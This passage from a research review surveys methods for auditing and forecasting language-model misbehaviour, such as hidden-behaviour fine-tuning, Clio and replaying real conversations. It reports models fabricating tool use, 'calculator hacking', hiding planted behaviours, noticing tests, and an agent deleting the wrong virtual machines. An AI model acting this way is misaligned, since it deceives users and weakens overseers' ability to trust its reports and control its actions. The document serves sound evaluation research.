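Narrow training can make these behaviours easier to find in a model's activations. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much unrelated text as specialised text, the activation traces became so weak that none of their investigators scored well on average. They also found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a language model into a chat model. The 91% success rate therefore can't be expected for behaviours that emerge from varied data. Unintended inputs can also trigger a behaviour. The Jane Street warm-up model was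 meant to respond to a specific request about pi, but it also responded to "What are the first 31415 digits banana".

Deliberate concealment can make planted behaviours harder to find. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that models trained directly to hide their abilities may be harder to detect than models that learn to do so by accident. Some misbehaviour that nobody planted is common enough to appear in replayed conversations.

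Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their replies, and five matching models to behave well throughout. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart using ten prompting attacks. They then trained all ten models on blatant examples of the misbehaviour, allowing only 5% of the parameters to change. The models with the hidden behaviour took it up faster than the matching models.

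They applied the same method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and the researchers' ordinary test prompts did not reveal it. Other researchers had found it through a large automated search for prompts. When only 5% of the adjustable parameters could change, Qwen reached 64% of the fabrication level it reached when all of them could. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found in Qwen, the figure was zero.

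Routine prompting can therefore miss behaviours that arise in ordinary training, just as it can miss planted ones. But Kane and colleagues could test only natural behaviours that somebody had already found, and their method requires an investigator to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it. It gives no estimate of how many unsuspected behaviours remain.

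## Observation: describing models from records of real use

Records of real conversations can reveal behaviours that nobody suspected, if users have already triggered them. The findings depend on whose conversations the records contain and on how researchers summarise hundreds of thousands of replies in a few statements.

### Whose conversations are on record

Two public logs hold about a million conversations each. To collect the first, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from April 2023 to May 2024. Users needed no account but had to agree twice that the researchers could publish what they typed. The release contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

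Zhao and colleagues expect that many of these users worked in IT or came from the Reddit forums where links to the service appeared. Anonymity may also have attracted requests that people would not make under their own names. Automated filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and users at 211 addresses submitted the same prompt for sexual stories a total of 3,903 times. People with confidential work or private worries had good reason not to use the service.

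The WildChat log is also old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, used it as a starting point for forecasts about newer models. About 67% of the conversations in the study's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Long tasks with tools were largely absent. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of non-conversational activity in its later traffic and avoids most of them by using only conversations from before September 2024.

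Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the second public log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, between April and August 2023 from a website where visitors could chat with one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Almost half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an open model. Many prompts are nearly identical, and scripts may have submitted some of them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. People who only wanted help with a task such as writing a letter probably used other services.

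Developers have far better records of their own users, but outsiders generally cannot see those records, and published studies leave some users out. Anthropic's main studies, for example, cover people who use the Claude.ai website on free or individual paid plans. They exclude business customers and software that calls the model directly.

Researchers may narrow a log further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws 100,000 English conversations from WildChat after removing explicit and adversarial ones and those where ChatGPT refused immediately. The exclusions suit a study of ordinary work, but they make the sample unusable for estimating how often ChatGPT refuses.

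### Clio: summarising conversations without reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses language models to read millions of private conversations. Anthropic's staff could not read that many, and users would not want them to. The system first extracts attributes, called "facets", from each conversation. Some facets, such as the number of turns, need only a count. For others, a model answers a question about the conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.

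Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups by assigning each to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its group, and repeating. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for the group. Clio arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

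To protect privacy, Clio instructs its models to omit private details from the conversation summaries and group descriptions. It also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from Clio's output despite these protections.

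Tamkin and colleagues checked the accuracy of the individual steps by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the user's requests from a long conversation. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

The researchers also tested the whole process on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. Because the researchers supplied the list of topics, the test shows that Clio can sort conversations into known categories. They checked the categories that Clio devised itself only by judging whether they looked sensible. A model wrote the test conversations, so they may be tidier than real ones.

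Clio can describe a system's behaviour as well as its users' requests. In one study, Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average rating in each group of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged harmless job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but missed translations of sexually explicit text. Few people would have thought to test the classifiers on Dungeons & Dragons statistics. These findings depend on Claude's ratings being right, and on 200 conversations those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings.

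### Claude's values in 308,210 conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Clio's methods to describe Claude's own behaviour. They took 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply required subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of the original sample. The same model then named the values expressed in each reply, where a value was any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide the reply.

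This produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Many others depended on the task, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, usually when someone wanted harmful or explicit content. It often expressed the same value as the user when it was supportive, but rarely when it resisted.

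Six reviewers checked the values that the model had extracted from 80 conversations and accepted them in 98.8% of cases. Two people labelling the same conversations independently, without seeing the model's labels, might agree much less often, but Huang and colleagues did not measure this. The labels can also be ambiguous. For example, a prayer that Claude writes on request expresses religious devotion, but it is debatable whether to count that as Claude's value. Using Claude to label its own replies may also add bias, for instance towards finding them helpful.

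### Testing statements about how texts differ

To find which values were typical of which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the number of conversations with both, O, with the number E that one would expect if values and tasks were unrelated. They calculated

r = (O − E)/√(E(1 − p)(1 − q)),

where p is the share of observations with the value and q the share with the task. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 conversations ask for relationship advice and 2% express "healthy boundaries". About 20 should then have both by chance. If 100 do, r is about 18, well above the 4.33 that they required to allow for testing 3,307 values. But r also grows with the amount of data. In a sample ten times as large with the same proportions, it would be 57, so a high r is strong evidence of a difference and not necessarily evidence of a large one.

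This calculation needs labels to count. A more open-ended approach is to give a language model samples from two sets of texts and ask how they differ. Its answers are only hypotheses until someone tests them on new texts. Suppose one hypothesis is that one chat model apologises more than another. A judge who does not know which model wrote which reply finds apologies in 60 of 200 new replies from the first and 20 of 200 from the second. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points. An investigator who tests many hypotheses needs a stricter threshold, because about 5% of the false ones would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level.

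Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, look for kinds of context in which one language model predicts text better than another. Their method needs the probabilities that the models assign to words, so strict black-box access is not enough. It uses existing text (about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other documents) rather than the models' own replies.

For each word, Tjuatja and Neubig combine an embedding of the word in its context with the probabilities that the two models gave it. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a set of 3,000 features and rebuilds each of these lists of numbers from a few of them. Words that activate the same feature tend to occur in similar contexts and show a similar gap between the models. For each feature, they take up to 50 of the words that activate it most and keep the feature if the gap is large enough, for example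 if the median difference in probability exceeds 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a label for each remaining group of words.

One such label might be "were" in phrases like "if you were". The larger models in the study were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. Models tuned for chat did worse on the text as a whole but better on some features of dialogue, and an average score would have hidden these exceptions.

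In a second round, Claude checks each label against examples from the group and can keep, replace or reject it. The researchers correct or discard labels that are still wrong. These checks establish that the label fits the selected words, but the model that did better on those words might not do better on other text that fits the label. Testing that would require new passages chosen by the label alone. Tjuatja and Neubig acknowledge that they rely largely on their own inspection of the results. As with the units of BERT, a pattern found in one collection of text may not hold in another.

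### When models have different users

Comparing models by their logs can be badly misleading, because users choose which model to talk to. In counts published by Zheng and colleagues, an automated filter flagged replies in 2.7% of conversations with Vicuna-13B and 21.6% of those with Vicuna-33B, an eightfold difference. The filter also flagged user messages in 3.2% and 22.8% of the conversations, respectively. For every 100 conversations with flagged user messages, there were about 85 with flagged replies from the smaller model and 95 from the larger. Most of the eightfold difference therefore came from what people asked for.

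The direction of a difference can even reverse. Huang and colleagues report how often Claude strongly resisted the user's values in their main sample, mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in a smaller sample from Claude 3 Opus.

| Conversations | Main sample | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.0% |

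Opus resisted more often overall, but less often in both of the tasks compared separately. Its higher overall rate must come from its other tasks or from a different mix of tasks. Some differences persisted within a task. In creative writing, Opus gave strong support in 58.7% of conversations, compared with 40.2% in the main sample, but people who deliberately chose Opus may have wanted different stories. Giving both models the same recorded prompts would remove this difference in audience.

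Users also adapt to a model, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests concern a subject the model always refuses to discuss. If half the people who ask about it stop asking, the refusal rate falls from 10% to 5.3%, although the model has not changed.

Changes in a model can be hard to separate from changes in its users. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to an OpenAI update on 27 June. The timing makes this plausible, but the mix of requests was also changing.

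### Contexts that nobody has tried

A log contains no information about requests that nobody has made. When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, earlier conversations could not show how people would misuse that ability, so staff had to wait for the first users and then ran Clio on their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, even in contexts that do occur. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse.

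### One reply to each prompt

A chat model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently next time. A log normally contains only one of the possible replies. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recorded replies are bad. The model might have a 2% chance of failing on every prompt, or it might always fail on 20 prompts and never on the others. A user who got a bad reply could usually get a good one by asking again in the first case, but never in the second. One reply per prompt is not enough to distinguish the two cases, but sending each prompt 100 times would be.

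*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) sets out a procedure for such repeated sampling. The investigator fixes the prompt and the model's settings, sends the prompt N times in separate sessions, and groups replies that mean the same thing. The share of replies in each group estimates the probability that the model will give a reply with that meaning. The method needs only the replies, so it works with strict black-box access.

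Suppose a model assesses a loan application and answers "approve" in 80% of runs, "refer to a colleague" in 15% and "reject" in 5%. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures the spread of these answers and is 0.88 bits here. The effective number of different answers is 2^H, or about 1.8. If the investigator adds the applicant's age and the shares become 60%, 15% and 25%, she can measure the change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Here it is 0.2, because a fifth of the probability has moved from "approve" to "reject". If she had sampled only one reply before the change and one after, the most likely result would have been "approve" both times, which would not have revealed the shift.

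Two finite samples of replies will be some distance apart even when nothing has changed, so Garcia-Lorite and Merino estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data. Rare replies may not appear in a sample. If a hundred runs produce no harmful reply, the rule of three only puts the probability of one on that prompt below about 3%. Repeated sampling describes the model's behaviour on one prompt in detail, but a small change in wording may produce a different distribution of replies.

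## Forecasts made by replaying users' conversations

OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation to forecast how a new model will behave. It takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and measures how often the replies are bad. Because both models answer the same prompts, a difference between their replies can't come from a difference between their users. Once people are using the new model, OpenAI can compare the forecast with what happened, which tests a black-box description of the model on the deployment distribution.

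### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. They delete everything after each sampled message, leaving a conversation that may include several earlier messages and replies. The new model then writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each kind on the list, they write fixed instructions for a grading model. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader marks. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

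As described in the first section, the deployment rate is the sum of P(x)·f(x), where P(x) is the frequency of an input and f(x) is the chance that the model misbehaves on it. Deployment simulation uses the new model's f but takes P from the old model's users. The forecast will therefore be wrong if people talk to the new model differently, or if the simulated conditions change how it replies. It may also miss behaviour that builds up over a conversation, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

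The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they reply. The study used about 700,000 of these conversations, from two weeks in March 2026, to check the forecasts for GPT-5.4.

The sample excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes OpenAI's employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, API use, and the coding agent Codex. It therefore misses much professional use.

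The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool returned. Some of these come from an earlier post on evaluations with production data, which Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published in December 2025. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each simulated and real conversation. If the grader misses half the cases of some misbehaviour in both sets, the forecast can match the later measurement perfectly even though both are too low.

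### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, covering 20 categories for each of three models. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. A forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 cases when the true number is 10.

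The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Assuming that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did gives a correlation of 0.87.

The table shows some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

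| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

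The researchers had planned a formal test of whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing changes. The test scores each forecast by how improbable the number of cases later observed would be if the forecast were right, then averages the scores over the categories. It penalises errors more in common categories, so the penalty for forecasting half the true rate is a hundred times as large at 200 cases per 100,000 replies as at 2. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test gave no evidence that it beats the simpler assumption overall.

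This result depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts, without which the average would have favoured the simulation. The researchers had first recorded GPT-5.2's real rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong number, the simulation did better, though not significantly (p = 0.20). They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it made their own method's results worse.

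The simulation did better where the rates changed a lot. In 11 categories the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation came closer than the no-change assumption in eight of them. In the other nine categories, it came closer in only three. OpenAI points out that large changes matter most for a decision about a release. But categories can be chosen by how much they changed only after the release, and choosing them this way puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage, because it is then wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every case.

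In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of these the real rate moved in the forecast direction. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it also predicted large falls in fabricated facts and calculator hacking, both of which rose.

### Comparison with deliberately difficult prompts

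OpenAI already used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, to judge whether a new model is safer than the last. Williams and colleagues compared this method with deployment simulation across nine categories of harmful content and three changes of model. In 13 cases, the real rate of harmful content changed at least 1.5-fold. They report that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

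Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where none of the models failed on any prompt. The prompts therefore predicted no change each time, although the real rate rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 to 18. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation's one miss was serious, because it forecast less sexual content from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.1, when the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

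To turn scores on Challenging Prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the three earlier models' test scores and real rates, both on a logarithmic scale. The resulting forecasts can be far off. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation's forecast was closer than the line's in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047 on the planned statistical test).

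That p-value comes from a second set of forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and those forecasts did not significantly beat either Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13) or the no-change assumption (p = 0.64). They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the outcomes no earlier than the next day. The new forecasts beat Challenging Prompts with p = 0.006. Afterwards they found an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They caution against treating the final result as confirmatory. They made the second set of forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but after the release that the forecasts were supposed to anticipate.

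### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

To find out where such errors come from, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the openings are then the right ones, so apart from sampling error, any gap between this replay and the real rate must come from the simulated environment. The gap between this replay and the original forecast must come from the openings, because the model and the environment are the same in both. Written as ratios, the two errors multiply to give the total:

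forecast / real rate = (forecast / own-conversation replay) × (own-conversation replay / real rate).

If one ratio is 2 and the other ½, they cancel and the forecast is right by luck. Williams and colleagues found that some errors did partly cancel. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking.

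This was a surprise, since one would expect the main difficulty to be that people use a new model differently. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated replies through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. Such a mismatch is easier to fix than an error in predicting what people will ask. However, the result comes from successive models in one series, with broadly similar uses. The researchers warn that it does not show how well the method would work if a new model suddenly gained an ability its predecessors lacked.

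Old conversations can also go out of date within a single model's deployment. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users may not account for all the variation. The weekly variation suggests that the newest conversations would make better openings than conversations drawn from the long windows used in the study.

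### Searching for misbehaviour nobody has listed

The audit is needed to find new kinds of misbehaviour, which a fixed list of categories can't reveal. The researchers applied it to a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and report that it would have found calculator hacking in advance. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. They call the result limited evidence because calculator hacking was relatively common in GPT-5.1.

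The researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4 at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and an audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. For a sample of that size, the rule of three would give a bound almost seven times lower. The researchers set a more cautious threshold because they did not expect the audit to detect a behaviour that occurred only once, but assumed it would always detect a new one that occurred at least ten times. At the threshold rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which brings the total chance of missing at least one to at most 5%.

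The calculation assumes that ten cases are always enough, but the study offers little evidence for this. Ten odd replies among 700,000 are easy to overlook, especially if each one seems harmless. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The next section covers other methods for rarer events.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

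A replayed conversation contains what a real user wrote, so it should give the model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by comparing its real conversations, replays of those conversations and traditional tests, which included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit deception.

First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from real use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. The third measure was metagaming, which OpenAI defines in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) as reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the situation presented to the model. A model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, whether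 or not it believes it is being tested.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, almost the same as for real conversations. On all three measures, the rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. The detector's reasoning suggests that it recognised traditional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

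These results are good evidence that replays look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. They don't quite show that a model couldn't distinguish a replay from a real conversation, since the detector separated tests from real use and never compared a replay directly with its original. Most of the advantage probably comes from using real messages, whether or not the sample is representative. OpenAI notes that many of its other evaluations also use real conversations and so avoid looking like tests.

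Two of the three measures also require the model to write down what it suspects. OpenAI found that metagaming in one scenario fell from 54.9% late in o3's training to 2.7% in the released version, but could not tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

A coding agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat. It may include hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers, and each result depends on the state of those files and computers at the time. Replaying the session on live systems would be dangerous, because the test is meant to find out whether an unreleased model does things like delete data or leak secrets, and it could do so during the test.

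Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the tool calls. They used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulating model had access to the original session, so it could return the same result when the new model made the same call. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run harmless commands on it. It could look up real tool calls and results from other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services.

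To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also similar to those in the real sessions.

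The first of the four aids is less useful when the new model does something its predecessor did not, because there is no original result to copy. Those may well be the sessions that are most important to simulate accurately. The 49.5% is also an average over many ordinary sessions and depends on how good the judge is. In OpenAI's two later tests, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated endings won about 42% of the time. The models under test had also changed, so the lower figure may reflect a better judge, a less realistic simulation or both.

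### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers don't have access to private ChatGPT conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a log of volunteers' chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new last reply for each conversation, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

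The mean error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weak guide to small differences between models, but a forecast within a factor of three is better than one might have expected from conversations two or three years old. The forecasts probably do this well largely because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common, as they did from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

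Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Withholding it from the grader raised the mean error for the misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect depends on the category. A grader can tell from the reply alone whether a model claims real-world experiences, but knowing how uncertain the model was helps in judging whether it concealed its uncertainty.

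A companion post by Sheahan and Carroll covers more models, including o3 and GPT-5, and its figures differ somewhat from the paper's. It reports a correlation of 0.65 between the rates from WildChat and those in real use. It also reports that replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. The old conversations therefore exposed a fault that did not exist in the models originally used in them.

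Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for six categories related to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. A fold error can't be smaller than 1, so the errors in these six would have to be at least about 37-fold. That is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6-fold over all misalignment categories, and they may have calculated the two figures differently. The lower accuracy is still easy to believe, because people in 2023 rarely gave a chat model tools and a long task.

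Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an automated auditor that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising, because WildChat conversations are brief and everyday while Petri's scenarios are elaborate. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat test may pick up a general tendency that also matters in extreme situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. They also worry that GPT-5.4 Thinking might favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias because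 o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Forecasts published since the study

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model, based on replays of conversations with GPT-5.5. To cancel out errors that affect both models, OpenAI compared Sol's simulated rates with those for GPT-5.5. It forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies), about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task. The simulation produced no calculator hacking.

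OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for the number of categories. If it tested about 20 categories, as in the study, about two would be expected to pass by chance, so some of the smaller forecast changes may be noise.

The card also reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misalignment. This checks only the environment. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but says it could not fairly compare them with the outcome because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. The last of the method's five steps, which makes the others credible, was therefore not carried out for GPT-5.5.

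OpenAI partly checked its forecasts for coding agents against real use. In simulations of work inside OpenAI, Sol took more severity level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of Sol, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user wanted deleted, so it ran the clean-up on three others. The agreement is encouraging, but the simulation did not rely only on the previous model's users, because some of the replayed sessions came from internal use of an earlier version of Sol.

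OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the exercise with 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings at severity 3 or above and 73 of Sol's. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain.

Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated sessions and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The comparison isn't exact because the original sessions came from several models, so OpenAI considers the realism test more informative about evaluation awareness. In that test, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but this excluded only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion.

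The other reason is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing misbehaviour it would have recognised before, and replaying more conversations would not correct this.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

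OpenAI made the models and the graders, collected the conversations and analysed the results. It has published unfavourable findings, including the failed comparison with the no-change assumption, but outsiders can't repeat the main study without OpenAI's private data. Other developers could try the method on their own models, and Williams and colleagues encourage them to test how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour.

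*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest outside evidence. It compared simulated and real conversations for four successive versions of a customer-service agent that answers questions about bank card delivery at Nubank. The study used a language model to play invented customers, who reacted to each of the agent's replies, rather than replaying real conversations. The simulator also made up the results of tool calls. Unlike replaying a single turn, this method lets whole conversations develop with the new agent, but the simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

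An automated grader checked for five kinds of failure, such as not reissuing a card, in 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations per version. The four versions' average scores in the simulated conversations were highly correlated with those in the real ones, but four points are very few for a correlation. Some of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, the company that makes the simulator.

Alcobaça and colleagues later used the simulator to choose changes to a successor agent and tested them on real customers. In one trial, a model selected using over 16,000 simulated conversations raised the share of customers who needed no human help by 8.82 percentage points. This supports using simulation to pick the better of two candidates. It is harder to establish whether simulation can forecast how often a rare failure will occur, and 250 conversations per version were too few to do so.

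## Estimating behaviours too rare to sample

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million will probably contain no examples of it. The rule of three then gives an upper bound about 30 times the true rate. Measuring a rate p directly with relative error r takes about 1/(p·r²) samples, so estimating this one to within roughly 10% would take a billion conversations. An investigator can instead make the failure more common and correct the estimate for that change, or extrapolate from the riskiest inputs in a manageable sample.

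### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the failure is common and then reweights the results. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the distribution of interest and q(x) its probability under the new one. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

E_p[F(x)] = E_q[F(x) · p(x)/q(x)],

because multiplying by q(x) to take the average on the right cancels the q(x) in the denominator. Each failure therefore counts not as 1 but as its weight, p(x)/q(x).

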